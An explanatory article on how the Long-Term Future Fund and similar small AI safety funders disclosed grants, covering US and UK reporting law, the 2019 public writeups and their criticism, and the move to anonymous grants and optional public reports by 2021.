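# Public Grant Writeups, Anonymous Grants and Transparency at Small AI Safety Funders

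## How small AI safety funds work and what they can disclose

A pooled fund collects charitable donations from many donors, and a few appointed managers decide who receives the money. Donors choose the fund and its broad purpose, but not the individual grants. In AI safety, the field that tries to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems, small pooled funds pay for work that many larger funders consider too small or too early, such as a few months of a researcher's living costs or the pilot of a proposed organisation. Each fund must also decide how much to publish about these grants, from little more than a yearly total to each recipient's name and the managers' reasons and misgivings.

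The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) worked this way from 2017 until it closed in August 2026. It was part of EA Funds, a group of pooled funds that came out of effective altruism (a movement that looks for ways to do the most good with limited money and time). EA Funds now operates within the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). By EA Funds' count, the LTFF made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million. The average grant was therefore less than $43,000, and many went to individuals or to projects with no previous funder.

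### Donors, managers and grantees

EA Funds argues that people who give alone mostly hear about organisations with communications staff and established networks, which tend to be the ones that least need another donation. Fund managers who have read thousands of applications can compare a new one with earlier ones, and a shared system for checks and payments makes each small grant cheaper to run. EA Funds concedes that some well-connected donors may do better on their own. Donors who leave the choice to fund managers because they do not know the field are badly placed to judge whether the managers chose well.

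According to its August 2026 announcement, *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) relied largely on managers who spent most of their time running organisations, doing technical research or working on policy, and a minority of it on grants. They could draw on knowledge from that work when making decisions, but they had little time for writing. The field is also small, so a manager who published a frank criticism of an applicant might well be criticising a colleague.

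EA Funds thinks a first grant of $25,000 often determines whether a pilot runs. A public entry about such a grant will hardly matter to a university, but for a grantee who is between jobs, it may be among the first results of a search for their name.

A registered charity held the fund's money and filed the accounts. For years that host was Effective Ventures Foundation in the UK, with an affiliated charity in the US. The accounting policy in Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)'s *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2025* treats money that donors give for a particular purpose as a restricted fund, which the charity must use for that purpose. The host also carries the legal risk. The Long-Term Future Fund's announcement lists grants to individuals among those that took disproportionate time and created disproportionate risk for CEA.

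### One stipend at six levels of disclosure

A fund can publish its total spending and, for each grant, the amount, the purpose, the grantee's name, the managers' reasons and doubts, and the outcome. In one fictional case, a fund pays $40,000 to a software engineer who wants to leave her job for eight months to study whether language models behave differently under test.

If the fund publishes only its total, say $4 million over 90 grants, a donor learns roughly how fast it is spending, and a later applicant learns that it is active. Another funder cannot tell whether anyone is already paying for research on model testing. The engineer has complete privacy but no public credential from the grant. Her grant is unreported, meaning it has no public entry of its own. The Transformative AI Fund, which EA Funds launched as the LTFF closed, plans to treat grants that need privacy this way, leaving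 them out of its database but counting them in its totals.

If the fund also publishes the purpose and the amount, the public can read "eight-month stipend for research on how language models behave under test, $40,000". The donor can now object to the kind of work or its cost. For the later applicant, this may be the most useful line the fund publishes, because it shows that the fund pays people to change careers and how much it pays. The other funder can see that the topic has some funding but doesn't know whom to contact. This is an anonymised grant because the entry omits the recipient's name. The engineer is fairly safe from being identified, unless so few people work on the question that the description gives her away.

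Publishing the engineer's name lets the donor look her up, follow her work and notice, for instance, that she shares a flat with one of the managers. The other funder can avoid paying for the same eight months twice, and the applicant can ask her for advice. The engineer gains a credential but loses control over who knows about the grant, so her employer may discover that she plans to leave before she has told anyone. Most public grant lists disclose about this much. EA Funds' *Grants Database* covers all of the group's funds and listed 1,591 grants made between 2017 and 2025. Visitors can filter it by fund, date, grantee and size or download the whole list.

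A writeup is a published explanation of why a fund made a grant, and writing one takes a manager's time. The engineer's writeup might record that her earlier side project was careful, that two researchers vouched for her, and that hardly anyone else was working on the problem. Donors can compare this reasoning with their own and decide whether to trust the manager with next year's donation. Other funders can borrow the analysis or find flaws in it. Later applicants learn what persuades the fund, which helps the good ones but also teaches the others what to imitate. A writeup of a successful application is mostly praise, so it usually reflects well on the grantee.

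Suppose the manager also writes that the grantee has never published anything, that her plan depends on finding a mentor, and that the chance of a useful result is about one in five. These doubts are about the best evidence donors can get of whether the managers see the risks they are taking, and they show applicants how much uncertainty the fund will accept. But another funder may reject the grantee's next application because of them, and she bears nearly all of the harm. A manager who foresees this may soften the doubts before publication, in which case the writeup is less candid than it appears to donors.

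The outcome is known a year or more later. Publishing it lets donors compare the one-in-five estimate with what happened, helps other funders decide whether to pay for a second year, and shows applicants which kinds of project succeeded. It gives the engineer an excellent reference if the research went well, but otherwise puts her failure on the public record. EA Funds expects most early-stage grants to yield little or nothing, with an occasional large success making up for the rest, so a fund that reported every outcome by name would mostly be publishing individuals' failures.

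A fund doesn't have to follow these levels in order. It can publish its reasons and doubts about a grant while keeping the recipient anonymous, or name many recipients without explaining why it funded them.

### Accounting for money and explaining judgement

Donors can learn where the money went from totals, purposes, amounts and names. To understand why the managers thought it should go there, they also need the managers' reasons and doubts. An outcome report can help donors check both the spending and the judgement, by showing that the engineer spent eight months on the research and whether funding her was a good decision.

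A payment and the judgment behind it need different kinds of checking. An auditor can match the $40,000 payment to a grant agreement and a bank record without making the engineer's name public, but cannot certify a hunch about a person's promise. To assess that hunch, an outsider has to read the reasoning, preferably as it stood before the result came in. Results alone are a poor guide when most grants fail, because a fund with excellent managers and a fund with careless ones may both show failures for years. A donor could not tell which kind of fund they had supported from a complete list of names and amounts.

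If a fund explains a grant without naming the grantee, donors can't tell whether the money went to a manager's flatmate. Conflicts of interest are hard for outsiders to assess without both the name and the reasons, which is partly why arguments about them get so confused. An essay on the fund's strategy doesn't answer a donor who asks who received the money, and a spreadsheet doesn't help one who wants to know why the fund backed a strange-looking project.

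### The legal minimum in the United States

Disclosure law deals mainly with accounting for money. Most US charities with broad public support file a public annual return, Form 990, with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). ProPublica, a news organisation, republishes these returns, including filings up to 2024 from Effective Ventures Foundation USA, which ran EA Funds as one of its main grantmaking programmes.

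A charity that makes grants inside the country attaches Schedule I to its Form 990. The IRS's *Instructions for Schedule I (Form 990)* (2024) require it to list every organisation that received more than $5,000 from it during the year, with the full legal name, address, amount and specific purpose. Grants to individuals go in a separate part of the form, which the charity completes if they exceed $5,000 in total. It reports each type of assistance, the number of recipients and the total cash, but does not name the recipients. The IRS counts stipends, fellowships and research grants as grants, so the engineer's $40,000 would be included in a line such as "research stipends, 31 recipients, $1.2 million". The charity must also state whether it keeps records of amounts, eligibility and selection criteria, and describe how it monitors the use of the money. A draft revision, the IRS's *Instructions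 for Schedule I (Form 990)* (2026), does not change how grants to individuals are reported.

If the engineer lived abroad, the charity would report her grant on Schedule F, where it again gives only the type of assistance, the region, the number of people and the sums. In an answer about US citizens living overseas, the IRS's *Exempt organizations annual reporting requirements* says that charities "should not report the names" of individual grantees, for reasons of confidentiality. The IRS's *Instructions for Schedule F (Form 990)* (2023) also direct filers to leave the name column blank for foreign organisations.

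Insiders are the main exception. Charities report certain dealings with "interested persons" on Schedule L. For grants, the IRS's *Form 990 Instructions for Schedule L* count members of the charity's grant selection committee as interested persons, along with their family members and businesses that such people control. This seems to cover a fund's managers. A charity can often leave out help that an insider receives on the same terms as everyone else, but a second page of the IRS's *Exempt organizations annual reporting requirements* says that grants for travel, study and similar purposes must be reported on the schedule. A fund would probably have to report a stipend to a manager's sister but probably not one to a manager's flatmate or former colleague, although ties of the second kind are more likely in a small field.

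Private foundations face a much stricter rule. These are charities without broad public support, typically funded by a single family or company, and they file Form 990-PF instead. The federal regulation, reproduced by FindLaw (2025), requires a foundation with at least $5,000 in assets to list every grant with the recipient's name and address, the amount, a concise statement of purpose and any relationship between an individual recipient and the foundation's managers or main contributors. It exempts needy people who receive no more than $1,000 in a year and have no insider connection. A business address may replace a home address. The IRS's *Instructions for Form 990-PF* include a code, "I", for recipients who are individuals. If a private foundation had paid the engineer, her name and the $40,000 would appear in a public document.

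### The legal minimum in the United Kingdom

British charities that prepare full accruals accounts follow a Statement of Recommended Practice, or SORP. *Introducing the Charities SORP 2026*, a presentation by the Scottish charity regulator, OSCR, stresses that compliance is a legal requirement. The current SORP, the Charities SORP-Making Body's *Charities SORP 2026* (2025), took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires a charity to split its grants between individuals and institutions and to analyse the total by type of activity. The charity need not name an individual recipient unless that person is a related party, broadly an insider or someone close to one.

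Under the SORP, a grant to an individual covers only money for the person's own direct benefit, such as hardship relief or an educational bursary. When a charity pays someone to carry out a research project, the SORP treats the payment as a grant to the institution that person is connected with. The engineer's stipend could be seen as support for retraining, which resembles a bursary, or as payment for a research project, which would count as a grant to her university if she had one. The SORP has no separate category for independent researchers without an institution.

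In practice the classification would rarely bring her name into the accounts, because the charity would name the institution instead. It must name an institution when the grant is material, meaning large enough to matter in the context of the charity's spending. It may withhold the name where disclosure could cause "serious prejudice" to the charity, the institution or someone who works there, with a risk of serious personal injury as the clearest case. It must then publish the number, total value and general purpose of the withheld grants and state that it has used the exemption. *Grant making disclosures under SORP 2026* (2026), a guide by the law firm Wedlake Bell, advises trustees to base the decision on risk rather than convenience, record their reasons and keep full details for auditors and regulators. Another exemption lets charitable trusts in England and Wales withhold recipients'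 names and grant amounts while the donor, or the donor's spouse or civil partner, is alive. The LTFF's British host could not have used this exemption because it is a company, not a trust.

That host's accounts show how little detail the rules produce. For the year to June 2025, Effective Ventures Foundation (UK) reported £12.7 million in grants to institutions, naming the recipients of most of that money, and £756,219 in grants to 224 individuals, none of whom it named in its analysis of grants. It combined about £1.2 million of the institutional total into one line for grants under £100,000, so a $40,000 grant to a small organisation could appear there without the recipient's name. The figures cover all of the charity's projects, including global health, and do not show the LTFF's grants separately. The charity prepared the accounts under the previous SORP, but the Charities SORP-Making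 Body's *Summary of changes SORP 2026* describes the changes to the section on grants as editorial.

A fund that mostly pays individuals through a public charity can therefore file every return and pass its audit while naming hardly anyone, which donors raised in later disputes. These rules also don't require it to say why it chose one applicant over another. The British rules come closest, since trustees are expected to explain how their grants serve the charity's purposes, but a general account of policy is enough. EA Funds went beyond what either country's rules ordinarily require of such charities when it published the names of individual grantees in its database, along with any reasons the LTFF's managers gave.

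## 2017 to 2019: From sparse updates to long published reasoning

EA Funds opened to donors in February 2017. By July 2018, the LTFF held more than $1 million and had made one grant, of about $14,000, to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that supports work on threats to humanity's survival. The LTFF's only manager, Nick Beckstead, worked full-time at Open Philanthropy, a far larger funder, and also ran a sister fund for building the effective altruism movement.

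### The complaint of 2018

The criticism came from people who followed the fund on the Effective Altruism Forum (EA Forum), the movement's main discussion site. One of their counts found $348,167 in the LTFF unspent, 95% of the total, all held in cash and earning no interest. Donors had no schedule of grants, so they couldn't tell whether to wait or give directly to a charity, and charities in the movement had said that a donation was worth 12% less to them if it came a year late. CEA staff had promised news within a couple of weeks at one point and before July at another, but neither update had appeared by late July.

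The fund's web page carried a warning that the manager would probably keep backing newer organisations, so donors also had reason to expect this. But in April 2018 Beckstead announced that he expected mainly to support organisations he already knew, had no time to vet unsolicited proposals for small projects, and would make grants and report on them about once a year. Anyone who gave in 2017 to help pilot projects get started learned this only a year later.

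Beckstead replied that Open Philanthropy could pay for most of the grants he wanted to make, and that he had focused there because it had more money. He agreed that the wording about newer organisations was too strong, and that a manager with more time would be better if CEA could find a qualified one. Not every donor minded, and one former CEA employee was grateful to leave the decision to someone who assessed such organisations for a living. Such a donor relies on the manager's record elsewhere and has little need for reports.

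In August 2018 Beckstead emptied both funds, giving more than $1 million to five well-known organisations. He published the same explanation for both funds, and an anonymous critic who counted one paragraph and four bullet points asked whether it was a joke or an insult. Other readers guessed at his reasons. One academic thought his decision to rule out university groups might reflect a bias against universities, until the head of operations at an Oxford institute replied that Oxford's pay rules would have been an obstacle. Another reader noticed that the payouts were 10 to 15% smaller than the balances reported in March. CEA explained that those balances had included large "testing" donations that never arrived.

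By November 2018 a committee was running the LTFF. Its five voting members were Matt Fallshaw, Oliver Habryka, Helen Toner, Matt Wage and Alex Zhu. CEA had picked them partly because they knew different people. Beckstead stayed on as an adviser.

### The April 2019 report

The committee took open applications, including the small unsolicited ones that Beckstead had turned away. Its first round of 2019 ran for a month, reopened for two weeks after an unexpected donation of about $715,000, and drew almost 100 applications. In April the Long-Term Future Fund (2019) posted 23 recommended grants, worth $923,150 in total, on the EA Forum. Three organisations accounted for $250,000 of the total, and the other 20 grants, of $10,000 to $70,000 each, went mostly to individuals. CEA still had to check that each grant was legal and charitable before paying it.

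The manager most enthusiastic about a grant wrote it up if they had time. Habryka, who worked on the discussion site LessWrong, wrote 15 of the 23 writeups, some of them many paragraphs long. Zhu wrote three, Toner wrote one, and Wage wrote four of a few sentences each. Wage explained a $40,000 grant by stating what the money was for, approving of the recipient's past work and adding that several people the managers trusted had recommended him. Donors could see from this that the managers had sought other people's opinions, but not what those people had said.

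When each grant's strongest supporter writes it up, the doubters' views are left out. The managers had scored applications from −5 to +5, and nearly every successful one had at least two fairly strong supporters. They published neither the scores nor the arguments of anyone who had voted low. Readers learned about the scoring only because one of them asked in the comments. Habryka replied that some managers had disliked the system because it favoured projects that everybody found vaguely good but nobody loved. The team had therefore tried a second method, in which each manager could direct 15% of the budget unless a colleague objected, and it produced almost the same list of grants.

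Habryka wrote in his introduction to the writeups that he thought funders in effective altruism gave little feedback. He wanted to set out "the real reasons" for each grant, his biggest hesitations, and enough of his general thinking for readers to understand his future decisions. He conceded that some grants had arguments that were easier to defend in public, but he tried to give the ones that had persuaded him, and apologised that a few would be hard to follow.

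Published writeups are more useful for judging managers when they give the reasons that actually decided a grant. A polished case written after the decision mostly shows that the manager can write one. If the deciding reason turns out to be wrong, donors learn something about how that manager will choose next time.

### A fan novel for young mathematicians

The most debated grant was $28,000 for copies of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a fan novel by Eliezer Yudkowsky whose characters solve problems by scientific reasoning. The applicant had arranged with the organisers of two mathematics olympiads, one of them for girls, to give the book as a prize to about 650 competitors. Each set of four hardback volumes, some 2,000 pages in total, cost about $43.

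Habryka assessed the likely impact by asking how the book affects its readers, whether olympiad competitors are good people to give it to, and whether the team could carry out the plan. He had seen a substantial number of the community's leading people, including some of the grantees and managers, arrive through the book. He also thought it taught readers to form hypotheses, test them and drop them when they failed. He considered the competitors very able and young enough to change course. He admitted that he knew little about the team. He had never met the applicant and had no strong endorsement of him, which made this "the weakest link in the argument". He was reassured that the team was coordinating with two groups that had run similar projects, and he thought little could go wrong.

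The evidence on the first question comes from people who read the book and stayed, and Habryka didn't estimate how many readers it had left unmoved. He also didn't estimate how many competitors would have read it anyway, although it was free online and, as he said in the comments, already fairly well known among them. Donors could see both gaps because he had divided his reasoning into steps and written them down. However, he gave no figure for the expected benefit, so they couldn't compare the books with anything else the fund might have bought.

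### A grant to a researcher whose direction the manager doubted

The fund recommended $30,000 for Alex Turner, a doctoral student in computer science who wanted to spend less time teaching and more on AI safety. Turner worked on impact measures, which are attempts to define how much an AI system changes its surroundings so that designers can limit those changes. Habryka admired how Turner had entered the field, by reading and publicly reviewing many mathematics textbooks, asking for criticism early, and starting on open problems before finishing the standard reading.

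Habryka did not think much of the research direction. He considered work on impact measures "very unlikely to result in much concrete progress" on the central problems, and he knew other researchers who agreed. He asked readers to take the grant as an endorsement of how Turner worked rather than of his topic. The enthusiasm of researchers whose judgement Habryka trusted overcame his doubts. Without it, he would have rejected the application, or at least recommended less money, for fear of drawing attention away from better approaches.

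A donor can tell from this that the fund was backing a person more than a project, and that Habryka had deferred to other researchers over his own technical opinion. The donor can't assess their opinions, because Habryka didn't name them or repeat their arguments. He did name Turner, whom he publicly and warmly recommended while expressing a reservation about his research.

### What commenters attacked and what the managers answered

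The thread under the report grew to more than 180 comments. One reader went through them and listed four grants, totaling $138,000, that still concerned several people: the novels, $70,000 for the forecasting platform Metaculus, and two grants of $20,000 to individuals who had no definite project.

Critics of giving away the novels argued that introductions to effective altruism were cheaper and more relevant, that olympiad winners could already reason, and that newcomers would lose faith in a movement that claimed to follow evidence but paid for fan fiction. Habryka answered that the organisers had read these novels and wanted to give them away, which was not true of the alternatives. He also thought it wrong to recruit schoolchildren into a movement, and wanted instead to help them think better and consider the long-term future. The applicant added that he had promised the organisers nothing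 unless he found a sponsor, and that the sets would probably cost less than $43 each.

Others asked why the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which teaches reasoning skills at workshops, should get $150,000 with no conditions when much of Habryka's writeup described his concerns about it. He had written that its founding staff had left and that it was struggling to attract good people. He replied that its past impact had been very large and that it badly needed money after cancelling a fundraiser. He also distrusted conditional grants because he thought an outside funder could easily demand a change that was harder than it looked, giving the organisation a motive to do the minimum. He planned to interview most of CFAR's staff before deciding on any further funding.

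Habryka gave no such answer to a question about Ought, a non-profit working on AI alignment. Wage had written that Ought was short of staff more than money, and a reader asked why it should then receive $50,000 instead of $15,000. Habryka had barely been involved in the grant, so he referred the reader to Wage and said he didn't know whether Wage would have time to reply. A short writeup leaves more to explain in the comments, which works only if its writer replies there.

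The most serious objection was to how the fund chose people. When asked why applications failed, Habryka said that some plans had seemed good but he could not assess the applicant without spending time he didn't have. Several readers took this to mean that an applicant needed to know a manager. Habryka denied it, saying that he had never dealt directly with about six of the grantees he had written up, but he agreed that recommendations from trusted people mattered a lot. He estimated that vetting a stranger properly took another five to ten hours, and that a round of 100 applications would require 250 to 500 extra hours from managers who were unpaid and had other jobs.

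Habryka's own disclosures had given readers grounds to worry about favoritism. One of the $20,000 grants was for a researcher who lived in the same group house as he did, and he was the grant's main supporter on the committee. He disclosed both facts in the writeup and added that he had seen no outside evidence clearly demonstrating the researcher's competence. Late in 2019 he argued that when people called a grant risky, they usually meant that managers could be steering money to their friends, rather than that the grant might achieve nothing. He gave this as one reason for writing at such length, because the fund could make more use of what its managers privately knew about people if outsiders could check the reasoning.

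### Two recommendations the fund never paid

The Long-Term Future Fund's payout page, *April 2019* (2019), lists 21 grants worth $875,150. The two missing grants are the $28,000 for the novels and the other $20,000 grant to an individual, which was to support someone recovering from burnout while she tried out new projects.

CEA turned down the $20,000 grant because it did not meet the legal requirements for grants to individuals. The managers recommended a revised version in the following round, and CEA declined again, this time because it considered the grant outside the fund's historical scope. A private donor who knew of the application funded the project instead. Another private donor paid for the novels before CEA decided.

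Both grants were on the reader's list of four, and the fund's explanations do not mention the criticism. CEA may have been influenced by the thread, or it may have applied its usual rules to two odd applications that were bound to trouble both lawyers and commenters. The managers withdrew none of their recommendations, and they had recommended the $20,000 grant a second time after reading all the criticism of it.

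Readers did get the managers to correct factual errors. Habryka had given one grantee the credit for running a conversation. The grantee pointed out that three other people had helped him run it, and Habryka promised to amend the text.

Habryka would not name rejected applicants without their consent, but he also offered to publish feedback for any who asked for it in the thread. The EA Hotel, which gave people in the movement nearly free lodging in the English seaside town of Blackpool, let him post the assessment he had already sent to its founder. In it, he had criticised the hotel for seeking press attention. The founder had replied by email that reporters had turned up uninvited and that he had refused about 20 requests since, so Habryka marked the criticism as mostly false when he posted the assessment.

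### What readers gained and what it cost

A reader who disagreed with some of the decisions thought significantly better of the fund for explaining them. Others said they were more confident that the fund was reaching small projects donors could not find themselves, or said they had learned what they might apply for. One found the report more informative than a typical one from GiveWell, a charity evaluator known for publishing its reasoning. Another compared it with the complaints of July 2018 and was pleased with the direction. These comments come from people who chose to post and don't show whether donations rose.

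The same admirers worried about the effect on fund managers. Habryka now had to defend each of his detailed writeups against strangers, some of them rude, and one commenter called this a strong disincentive to writing more. Another thought that harsh treatment of earlier managers had already made it harder to find new ones. Readers proposed paying the managers for this work, or spending about 5% of the fund on a secretariat. Habryka was too busy to reply at length, but he said that pay would make little difference to him or his colleagues and that he was on the whole happy with how the conversation had gone.

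He had written up all four grants on the critical reader's list. That is weak evidence that frank writeups draw more criticism, because he wrote most of the report and these were unusual grants. But critics of the CFAR grant were largely quoting doubts he had stated himself. Zhu had recommended $30,000 for a man he had once founded a company with. Zhu disclosed the connection and stated no doubts, and that grant is not on the list.

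Grantees had less say than the managers in what became public. Habryka quoted applications at length, and one quotation included details of the applicant's health, which a hostile commenter mocked. Other grantees read claims that their grants were sinecures or favours to friends. A rejected organisation that asked for feedback was told publicly that Habryka had had "relatively bad experiences" with some of its team. One commenter predicted that grantees would become less willing to let the fund discuss them in public. Another, concerned about the movement's reputation rather than the grantees, wrote that a grant like the one for the novels should be made privately or not at all.

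No grantee in the thread reported losing other funding because of doubts published in a writeup, but that kind of harm is hard to observe because a funder who passes over an applicant after reading an old writeup has no reason to tell them why.

### Shorter reasons by November

The Long-Term Future Fund (2019) used the long format for one more round, in August 2019, when it reported 13 grants worth $439,197. Habryka drafted his writeups with Ben Pace, a LessWrong colleague, as he had in April, and Aaron Gertler helped edit them. Habryka warned readers against adding up his criticisms, writing that he could find faults in almost every project the fund supported and still think the round as a whole very good. He guessed that it was about 25% less cost-effective than the April round.

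The managers had also begun to handle conflicts of interest differently. Zhu recommended $23,000 for someone who had been living with him and doing odd jobs for him, and this time Habryka added a separate assessment of the grantee. That gave donors a second opinion, though Habryka also knew and liked the grantee.

The Long-Term Future Fund still named its grantees as a rule. Its managers withheld the name of one person they had recommended for a grant, who had asked for privacy after accepting money from another source. The fund explained that it would have published the name if it had paid the grant itself.

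In November 2019, Habryka reported 15 grants with a stated total of $471,000 and apologised that restructuring, fundraising and a debate about the fund's scope had left no time for the usual detail. (The listed grants add up to $468,000. After a reader spotted two different amounts for one grant, the fund corrected the entry but not the total.) Habryka wrote every explanation himself, mostly in a paragraph or two, and said that they reflected the team's shared view more than usual.

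The shorter writeups mainly left out the managers' doubts. A mathematician received $43,000 to spend a year moving into AI safety, based on a good internship and a favourable opinion from one researcher there. Habryka based a $10,000 grant mostly on referrals and his trust in the recipient's mentor. The entries still show whose opinion the managers relied on, but hardly any include a reservation like the one about Turner's research or identify the weakest step in the argument. Donors could see where the money went as well as before, but they had much less information for judging the managers. The post received 11 comments.

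Habryka had promised more detailed explanations of the November grants within a few weeks. When a reader asked about one of the grants, he postponed answering, hoping to set aside time in February 2020. The fund kept publishing regular reports for a while, until a database replaced them, but the more detailed explanations do not seem to have been published. In December 2025 the post still had only the short version.

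## 2020 to 2021: The first anonymous grant and the end of mandatory reports

In 2019 the LTFF's managers believed they should name anyone the fund paid. They made their first exception in November 2020, for a doctoral student who did not want a personal writeup. A year later, EA Funds made public reports optional for all its applicants.

### A grant to an unnamed student

The Long-Term Future Fund (2020) received three times as many applications in its November round as in the previous one. It supported ten projects with up to $355,000 and made one further grant of up to $150,000 outside the round. The fund's *November 2020* (2020) page lists a total payout of $505,000 on 29 November.

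The managers were trying to be more open about their methods. In the Long-Term Future Fund's *September 2020* (2020) report, they had promised a document on how they chose grants, partly because of feedback from donors and applicants, and they published one with the November grants. But they had also heard that their payout reports might put off individuals who didn't want a detailed public description of their grant. They urged these people to apply anyway. They already showed every writeup to the grantee before publication, and they now said they could also refer an application to private donors who publish no reports, or might be able to make the grant anonymously.

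The first recipient listed is anonymous and was to get up to $40,000 to support "a PhD student's career in technical AI safety". Adam Gleave, one of the fund's five managers, wrote the entry. The student's university paid so little that it hindered their research, both directly (they couldn't afford a new laptop, for example) and by raising the risk of burnout. Gleave thought the student had a strong record in technical AI research and clearly wanted to work on safety in the long term. The student was applying to other funders and would return some of the money if those funders said yes.

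The only reason given in the entry for anonymity is "a strong personal preference against a personalized public report", and the fund did not publicly explain the preference further. It reported the grant anonymously, with the student's permission, because the managers thought the grant was valuable and wanted other applicants to know that they could also ask for anonymity.

Donors could still see the grant's amount and purpose, the managers' reasons for making it, and one doubt about it. That was more than they had learned about most of the named grants of November 2019.

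### What an outside reviewer can check

Gleave acknowledged that anonymous grants make it harder for donors to hold the fund to account, so he reported that all the managers had agreed to the grant and that none had a conflict of interest. The fund did not normally require unanimity. It decided by average score, so a grant could pass if a minority of managers strongly supported it and the rest were lukewarm. Still, knowing that the managers agreed with one another does little to help donors check their decisions.

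The fund also asked Rohin Shah, a well-known AI safety researcher unaffiliated with it, to review the grant. Shah had no doubt that it deserved funding. He worried mostly that the student might leave AI safety after finishing the doctorate, but he considered this a fairly small risk.

A review like this can replace some of what a donor would do with a name. Few donors could judge a doctoral student's technical record even if they looked it up, but Shah could. That judgement matters a great deal for grants of this kind. In the Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) report, Gleave explained how he valued extra money for graduate students in general. He would be very excited to buy an additional hour of the median junior safety researcher's time for $50, would still weakly favour paying $100, and would lean against paying $200. At $100 an hour, a $40,000 grant has to produce 400 extra hours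 of work. Donors can dispute all of that without knowing who the student is. But Gleave added that he could easily go four times higher or lower depending on the candidate, which is a sixteen-fold range. When the grant is anonymous, donors have to trust the fund manager's assessment of the candidate, and a review by an outside expert gives them a second opinion to rely on.

The review was narrower than public scrutiny. The managers picked the reviewer and summarised his opinion in two sentences. They didn't publish what material he had read or whether he knew the student, an obvious question in a small field. He assessed only one grant, so he couldn't tell donors whether the managers had passed over a better applicant they hadn't heard of. Donors also had to accept the managers' statement about conflicts of interest, because outsiders couldn't notice a connection the managers had forgotten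 or thought too slight to mention. People who knew the student's work also couldn't correct mistakes in the writeup, the way one grantee had in April 2019.

Another limit is that the public has no way to find out whether the student stayed in AI safety, which was Shah's own concern. The fund would know more. Gleave explained in December 2020 that all grantees had to submit progress reports on how they had spent their money, and that the managers evaluated past work in detail when someone applied for a renewal. These checks presumably covered anonymous grantees too, but donors did not see the results.

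Gleave was also considering more systematic evaluation of past grants. Most were too small to justify the work, so the fund would have to choose a few. He thought evaluations meant to hold the fund accountable should focus on grants that were controversial among donors or that involved potential conflicts of interest. Donors are unlikely to start a controversy about a recipient they can't identify, so an anonymous grant might escape this kind of evaluation too.

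### The feedback the fund asked for

At the end of the entry, Gleave asked readers whether the fund should make anonymous grants in future and whether it should do more to stay accountable. The Forum post received five comments, including one that its writer later deleted. Only one of the other four addressed his questions.

That commenter strongly supported anonymous grants, provided that someone suitable outside the fund reviewed them. The commenter wrote that graduate students do not necessarily benefit from being publicly known as well funded, and that privacy might keep some people in the field who would otherwise leave research or apply only for less public grants, probably to work on other topics. The commenter disclosed having received one grant from the fund and applied for another, but said they had no interest in anonymous grants for themselves.

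Nobody in the thread proposed another safeguard. The fund had also invited comments by form and email, so it may have heard more in private. Its consultation drew one favourable public reply, from a past grantee, whereas the named grants of April 2019 had set off a long argument. An anonymous entry gives critics less information to assess, so the lack of public criticism is poor evidence that donors approved.

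In the Long-Term Future Fund's public question-and-answer session that December, Jonas Vollmer, the head of EA Funds, said that giving to the fund required a lot of trust because many of its grants were speculative and hard for outsiders to understand. He saw significant demand from donors for an option that required less trust, and was considering a second fund that would support better-known institutions.

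### Stricter wording in May 2021

The May 2021 report covered 27 grants worth $1,650,795. It repeated the invitation to people who disliked detailed reports. In November the managers had written that they might be able to make an anonymous grant. They now wrote that they could make one, or refer applicants to private donors "whose grants needn't involve public reporting".

The managers had referred two grants worth $120,000 to private funders in that period. A referral protects the applicant completely, and the fund's own donors have less reason to complain because the money isn't theirs. It also removes the grant from the evidence those donors use to judge the managers. If the managers refer the applications that are hardest to explain, the published list will look more conventional than their actual taste. Privacy was only one reason for referrals. Gleave said in the December session that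 the reason was often logistical, when CEA would have had trouble making the grant. Other grants needed more background than a short public writeup could give, and the managers could explain them at length to a single committed donor.

Evan Hubinger, a temporary manager that round, wrote up an anonymous grant of $33,000 for research on how AI systems learn from human preferences. He set a condition that had not appeared in November. The fund would make a grant anonymously only if it found the applicant's reasons for anonymity "sufficiently compelling", and he believed this applicant's were. He reported no conflicts of interest. The fund again consulted an outsider, Daniel Ziegler of OpenAI, who thought the grant looked "pretty solid".

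Hubinger also wrote that he was only moderately excited about the project and that the grant was somewhat speculative. Another funder might hold that remark against a named applicant, but it could do little harm to an anonymous one. Anonymity can therefore make a writeup more candid, if the managers still write one.

His condition gave donors some protection against routine secrecy, but they couldn't check how the managers applied it, because publishing a compelling reason for privacy would often reveal what the applicant wanted kept private. The condition was also hard on the applicants it was meant to help. Someone with a health problem would have to describe it to the managers to keep it out of a report, without knowing beforehand whether the managers would find the reason compelling enough, so the most worried people might still not apply.

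### The policy of 13 November 2021

EA Funds dropped the condition six months later. Vollmer and Asya Bergal, who now chaired the LTFF, announced the change on the EA Forum in *Public reports are now optional for EA Funds grantees* (abergal and Jonas_, 2021). Public reports became "explicitly optional" for applicants, who no longer had to give a reason for opting out, and EA Funds updated its application form to match.

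Under the policy, declining a public report "may slightly decrease" an established organisation's chance of funding but would "very rarely affect" the chance for individuals and new organisations. EA Funds promised to contact anyone in the latter group for whom it would make a substantial difference. It was also generally happy to leave individuals out of an organisation's public report on request.

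If the managers did not want to make a grant privately with EA Funds money, they might ask the applicant's permission to forward the application to private donors they knew or to other large funders in the field.

The announcement doesn't explain why established organisations got less favourable terms, but there are good reasons for the difference. An organisation's prospects rarely depend on one search result, as a young researcher's might. Anonymity would also have given organisations only partial privacy at best, because a US charity's annual return would usually name the domestic organisations it funds.

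Vollmer and Bergal did not say what donors would see in place of a report. A grantee who opted out might be listed anonymously with an amount and a purpose, or left off the list entirely. The post also did not require a unanimous vote or an outside review for private grants, although the fund had used both to reassure donors about the first one.

### Bergal's reasons and a reader's proposal

In early December a reader called the loss of transparency problematic and asked for the reasons. Bergal replied the same day that several people had told EA Funds they weren't applying because they didn't want a public report. She sympathised with many of their possible motives, such as worrying about future job prospects or not wanting it widely known that they needed money for mental health support. She wanted the LTFF to become a good default source of funding for individuals and new organisations,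 which it couldn't be if publicity kept some of them away. On balance, she thought funding more people was worth being less transparent.

Her evidence shows that the problem existed but gives little idea of its size. She didn't say how many people she meant by "several", and nobody can know whether the fund would have accepted them. Applications had tripled in November 2020 while the fund was still publishing detailed reports, and the managers attributed the rise mainly to better outreach. The reports didn't prevent growth, but they may still have deterred some good applicants, and the fund would know about those people only if they mentioned that the reports had put them off.

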